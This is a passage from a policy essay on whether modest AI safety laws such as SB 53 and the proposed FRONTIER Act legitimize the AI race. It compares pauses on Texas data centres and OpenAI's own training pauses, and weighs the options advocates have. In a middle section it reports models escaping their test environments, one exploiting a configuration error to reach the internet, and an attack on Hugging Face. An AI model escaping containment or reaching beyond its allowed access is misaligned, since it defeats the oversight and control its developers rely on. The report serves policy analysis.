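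By 5 November, companies had answered for 93 percent of the projects. In mid-November, the governor's office told the environmental regulator that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centres might affect nearby communities, and the regulator began processing permits again, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. ERCOT was not due to publish its findings until December. One of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

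This is the best real example of what critics fear. Officials had withdrawn their approval, then restored it once companies filled in a questionnaire, before the public could learn the answers. Abbott may have wanted to restart the permits anyway, since he had lost his bid for re-election on 3 November and his successor, Gina Hinojosa, had promised a moratorium. Even so, the completed questionnaire gave him a justification he would otherwise have lacked.

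The questionnaire satisfied the officials who ordered it, but it made opponents of the projects angrier. The campaign group Public Citizen called on the regulator's commissioners to resign, and a researcher at the environmental group FracTracker Alliance called the episode "political theatre". Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen thought the decision would strengthen demands for Hinojosa to take a firm line, according to CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says*.

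### Pauses that companies chose

OpenAI paused work twice in 2026 after its models escaped their test environments. In August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, and that one new monitoring system increased the computing needed for the work it monitored by about 20 percent.

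In September a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research systems and repaired the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research described several other weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They said they had not verified the company's repairs of these weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

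| Pause in 2026 | Who ordered it | What it stopped | What could continue | What ended it, or will end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, July | The governor | Environmental permits for the largest new data centres | Smaller projects and sites that already had permits | The end of a year, or an earlier decision by the governor |
| Texas, August | The governor | New connections to the main grid | Approved, self-powered and off-grid sites | Completion of the audit, due in December |
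| Texas, September | The governor | Environmental permits for data centres | Construction already under way | A notice that ERCOT had gathered its information |
| OpenAI, August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models it meant to release | Smaller training runs and tests | OpenAI's own judgement, after two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Other developers' training | OpenAI's own judgement, after 11 days |

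No regulator ordered OpenAI to stop, and it didn't need a regulator's approval to start again. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own framework, which may have given it more reason for caution, but OpenAI adopted that framework long before the law. OpenAI had also lost some goodwill among officials by August, when several state attorneys general wrote to it. Fear of what governments might do next could have contributed to the pauses, alongside fear of another escape. A disclosure law could not have removed either fear, because OpenAI's problem was that its models kept escaping.

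OpenAI said publicly in August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI with Meta, which was speeding up. If one company pauses and another uses the time to catch up, the pause may affect who leads the race more than how fast it goes.

### The dilemma for the charge

Modest rules can do much harm by legitimizing the race only if the race needs regulators' approval. If it does, withholding approval is a way to slow the race, and the critics have good reason to want safety advocates to withhold their support. But doing so would help only if the advocates' support is what supplies the approval.

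The evidence is mixed. Developers had money, customers and federal support before the state laws, and the White House kept backing the race while attacking such laws. But investors became alarmed when voters turned against data centres, and operators in Texas hurried to meet the governor's terms. Governments and local communities can withhold something that developers need, even if they have not yet withheld enough to slow them much.

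The evidence that advocates supply this approval is much weaker. The Illinois House passed its audit law unanimously, so safety groups could not have stopped it by objecting. In Texas, officials restarted the permits despite objections from the campaigners who cared most. Advocates may matter more where a vote is close, or where a legislator relies on their word to judge a technical bill. In those cases a critic would have to show that a particular group's endorsement changed votes or calmed the public, not just that the group appeared in a press release.

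A critic can answer that money and rivalry drive the race, and that approval matters because it keeps governments from stopping it. A developer may not need public trust until just after a disaster, when legislators decide whether to shut down training. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up P4 as a separate claim. The charge then rests on P3, the claim that modest rules weaken pressure for real limits, and the evidence for P3 comes mostly from experiments on other topics.

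The critics' case is stronger when a government has already imposed a pause and will lift it in return for a law. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". Suppose his bill became law, and Congress then passed a national version of SB 53. Companies would say that Congress had met the condition and construction could resume. Whether a disclosure law safeguards the public is a matter of opinion, so the views of people who had warned about the danger would carry unusual weight. If they endorsed the law, they would help replace the pause on construction with a much weaker limit.

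Nobody traded away a pause for SB 53 in 2025, because California had none to give up. Texas may soon have one, since Hinojosa has promised to hold up data-centre approvals from January until legislators pass new protections. But the protections under discussion there concern water, electricity and noise, so legislators could satisfy her, and construction could resume, without addressing AI safety.

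## Which features of a rule make it work as an endorsement?

Critics and defenders usually argue about modest rules as a group, but some laws give companies far more approval than others, so advocates asked to endorse a national AI safety law need to know what is in it. Approval does no harm if the company has earned it. A law becomes a false endorsement when it makes people more confident in a company than the law's checks justify.

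### Five questions to ask of a law

Five features of a law largely determine how much approval it gives a company, and how much of that approval the company has earned:

- Does compliance shield a company from liability?
- Does the state certify anything, or does it only receive documents?
- Can anyone stop a model?
- Do evaluators answer to a public standard?
- May companies advertise their compliance?

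A liability shield is the strongest endorsement a legislature can give, because it makes courts treat a company as careful enough whatever the facts. Without one, every lawsuit reopens the question of whether the company was careful enough, and a trial can expose internal documents, as tobacco trials did.

An official certificate impresses people more than a receipt for documents, so certification adds to a company's legitimacy. But if the certifier examined the model and could have refused, the company has earned some of that trust. A state that only collects companies' reports gives less approval, though some people may still mistake collecting them for approval.

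If officials can stop a model, their decision not to stop it is some evidence about its safety. But their inaction shows little about slower dangers if they may act only when a disaster is close, and the public may still take it as a sign of safety. A power that officials could not realistically use might reassure people more than if officials had no power at all.

Evaluators who check a company against its own promises can only report whether it kept them. Under a public standard, a company that promised little can still fail, and outsiders can compare results. Approval under a public standard is therefore better deserved, provided the standard is demanding.

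Advertising rules most directly affect P2, the belief that compliance shows responsibility. Congress banned tobacco companies from implying that the FDA had approved their products, and a legislature could apply the same rule to AI companies at almost no cost. Siméon Campos's disclaimer would go further by requiring companies to state that nobody has found their limits sufficient. Companies might challenge this requirement in court, as tobacco companies did with picture warnings.

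### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which they then split into smaller bills to suit the committee system (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety provisions became the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which they introduced on 23 July.

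The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sets three levels of duty. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that they follow it. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also hire a licensed verifier.

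The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so it could stop companies from promising very little. Developers would have 72 hours to report a loss of control or a theft of model weights, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report its models' attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not cover. But the department could only raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, so a dangerous model trained with less computing would stay outside the law until Congress changed it.

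The verifiers would be private organizations that the developer hires and the department licenses. They would need to be independent of the AI industry and would have access to unredacted documents. At least every six months, a verifier would report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress a bad result. The department would have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose clients proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had found the weakness and recommended a repair that the developer failed to make. This would discourage verifiers from being lenient to win business, which Charlie Bullock feared would happen under Anthropic's draft bill.

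However, victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, and a verifier that followed the rules cannot be guilty of it. The bill gives developers no similar protection. It also sets no penalty for a developer that leaves a reported weakness unrepaired, although the department's regulations might require repairs.

Verifiers would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier values a model's benefits at $500 billion and finds a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $20 trillion. The expected loss is $200 billion, so the model passes. The developer would not have to cut the risk to 0.1 percent, even if it could do so cheaply. A more useful model could pass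 with a higher risk.

The Secretary of Commerce could order a company to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Normally the company would first get a chance to fix the problem, but in an emergency the order could take effect immediately. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the secretary made new findings. A lawsuit would not automatically suspend a final order, and a court could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Penalties for breaking an order would reach up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. Anthropic's draft would have required the department to persuade a court first.

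The bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending", which might cover a model able to guide a biological attack even before anyone plans one. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the verifier system and supports the bill, seems to read the term more narrowly. Fathom wants the government to be able to make companies close known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

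The July text bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Its definition of audits appears to include any requirement that developers get approval before training or releasing a model. If so, a state could not set up a licensing system to prevent catastrophes, one of the limits that critics of modest rules want.

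States would keep their general laws, so California could probably continue its public nuisance suit against OpenAI. States could also regulate businesses that use AI, and protect minors. It is unclear whether laws already in force, such as SB 53, would count as "new". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office said the June draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. That draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The July bar covers fewer laws but has no end date.

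On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would replace the bar with "floor" preemption, which overrides weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in force. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are stricter. For example, a state law might require reports within 24 hours, but only of incidents that injured someone, making it stricter than the federal law on timing but weaker on scope.

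The bill is not close to becoming law. The House sent it to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by early September. Obernolte then hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By 1 December he had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and she was considering going ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues. She had not released the full text by late November. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, it must start again in the next one, where Democrats will control both houses. President Trump could still veto it.

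### Five proposals compared

| Question | California, SB 53 | Illinois, SB 315 | Illinois, SB 3444 (proposed) | Anthropic's draft bill | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does compliance shield the developer? | No | No | Yes, unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly | No shield reported; Anthropic's June framework opposed one | No, but verifiers are almost immune |
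| What does the government certify? | Nothing; it receives documents | Nothing; a private auditor checks compliance | Nothing; the company publishes a plan | Nothing; evaluators register and certify themselves | The verifiers, who then judge the developer |
| Who can stop a model? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The Secretary of Commerce |
| What standard do evaluators apply? | No evaluators required | The developer's own framework | No evaluators reported | No government standard | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk |
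| May companies advertise compliance? | Yes | Yes | No ban reported | No ban reported | Yes |

SB 3444 does worst, because it would have given companies protection in court in exchange for a document that nobody had to check. SB 53 gives companies little official approval, so its effect on opinion depends mostly on how politicians and companies describe it. Illinois's audit gives a company more to boast about. It could reassure people more than SB 53 does without giving them much more reason to feel safe, unless auditors publish embarrassing findings.

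The FRONTIER Act would give companies the most approval of the five, since a developer could announce that a federally licensed verifier had found its safeguards acceptable. That approval would also have the most substance behind it. Because officials could halt development, the act is not purely a modest rule, which makes it harder to defend P1, the claim that such rules leave the pace of development untouched, in this case. The act's ban on false statements covers reports on individual models but not advertising.

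### Salib's case for taking what is available

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, Salib (2025) argued for accepting a good targeted law when one is available. He was answering three writers who agreed that AI might cause mass casualties but criticized SB 1047 or the RAISE Act for vague wording, weak enforcement and the lack of a uniform national rule. Salib replied that most of these criticisms would apply to any law.

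He argued that rejecting a bill makes sense only if its opponents can describe a better one and have reason to expect Congress to offer it. He saw little chance of that under the Trump administration. He thought the next bill would probably be worse, because most AI bills were "horrible". He also thought waiting was dangerous, because language models had taken only four years to go from "useless curiosities to elite computer programmers". If conflicting state laws became a problem, Congress could override them then.

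This is a good answer to people who want a tidier law, but it doesn't address the charge that modest rules legitimize the race. Salib assumes that passing a modest law leaves stronger ones just as achievable later. Critics who believe P3, the claim that weak rules reduce pressure for real limits, think it makes stronger laws less likely.

Events since 2025 support both sides. The version of the RAISE Act that Salib defended required "appropriate" safeguards against unreasonable risks of disaster, but the final version dropped this requirement, so supporters got less than he expected. He was right that Congress would not act soon. The state laws also served as a template for Congress. The FRONTIER Act borrows much of their wording and adds a power to stop models. This is some evidence against P3.

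### Support, neutrality or opposition

The most common choice is to support a bill while saying that it isn't enough. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, called the FRONTIER Act a "positive step" because it recognizes that frontier AI needs dedicated oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). These supporters can accept P1 and P2 but have to reject P3 or P5, because they believe either that the bill won't reduce the chance of real limits or that its benefits are worth the reduction.

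They can also try to make P3 false by explaining the bill's limits. In the carbon tax experiments, support for the tax recovered when participants learned how little the weaker policy would achieve. A specific warning, for example that a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe could pass, should work better than saying that more work remains. But sponsors may quote the praise and leave out the warning. Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road" and keep the United States the global leader in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

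An advocate who stays neutral can still publish an analysis, testify and propose amendments. Neutrality suits someone who accepts P2 and thinks their own name would add undeserved reassurance, but is unsure about P3 and P5. It may reduce their influence, since legislators have less reason to bargain with a group whose support they cannot win. The loss is smaller where a bill already has enough votes. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits. One more endorsement of those measures would probably change little.

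Many people have opposed the federal proposals for reasons that don't depend on any of the five premises. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called overriding state laws a "generational mistake", Roll Call reported. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). In June, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the three-year freeze, Broadband Breakfast reports. Five months later, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. The election may have influenced her more than the letter did, but the episode shows that opponents of one clause can get a better bill without rejecting regulation.

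Opposing a bill because it would legitimize the race is justified only if all five premises hold and the opposition would make a difference. The best argument for opposing it is that real limits may be closer now than before, so weakening support for them would do more harm. In an Annenberg survey that Hendrix cites, 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The summer's escapes showed legislators a concrete danger, and voters have elected governors who promised to pause data centres.

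If Congress responds by passing one frontier AI law, it may not return to the subject for years, as happened with chemicals after 1976. The 1965 cigarette law had an expiry date that made Congress return to it, but the July text has none. Verifiers would depend on frontier development for their income, and they could report every six months that its risks were acceptable. Under the July text, states could not respond with their own licensing systems. Someone who accepts this argument could reasonably have supported a disclosure bill in 2025 and oppose a stronger one in 2027.

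The weak point in this argument is that Congress may be unlikely to pass real limits even without a weaker law. President Trump can veto bills until January 2029, so the chance in the next two years may be only a few percent. If Congress adopts floor preemption, states could still pass stricter laws in the meantime. The licensed verifiers and the power to halt development would also be useful parts of any later licensing system.

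An undecided advocate can make support conditional on particular clauses. For the FRONTIER Act, these could include floor preemption, an expiry date and a ban on implying that the government has approved a model. Trahan has not yet published the full text, so she could still include all of them.
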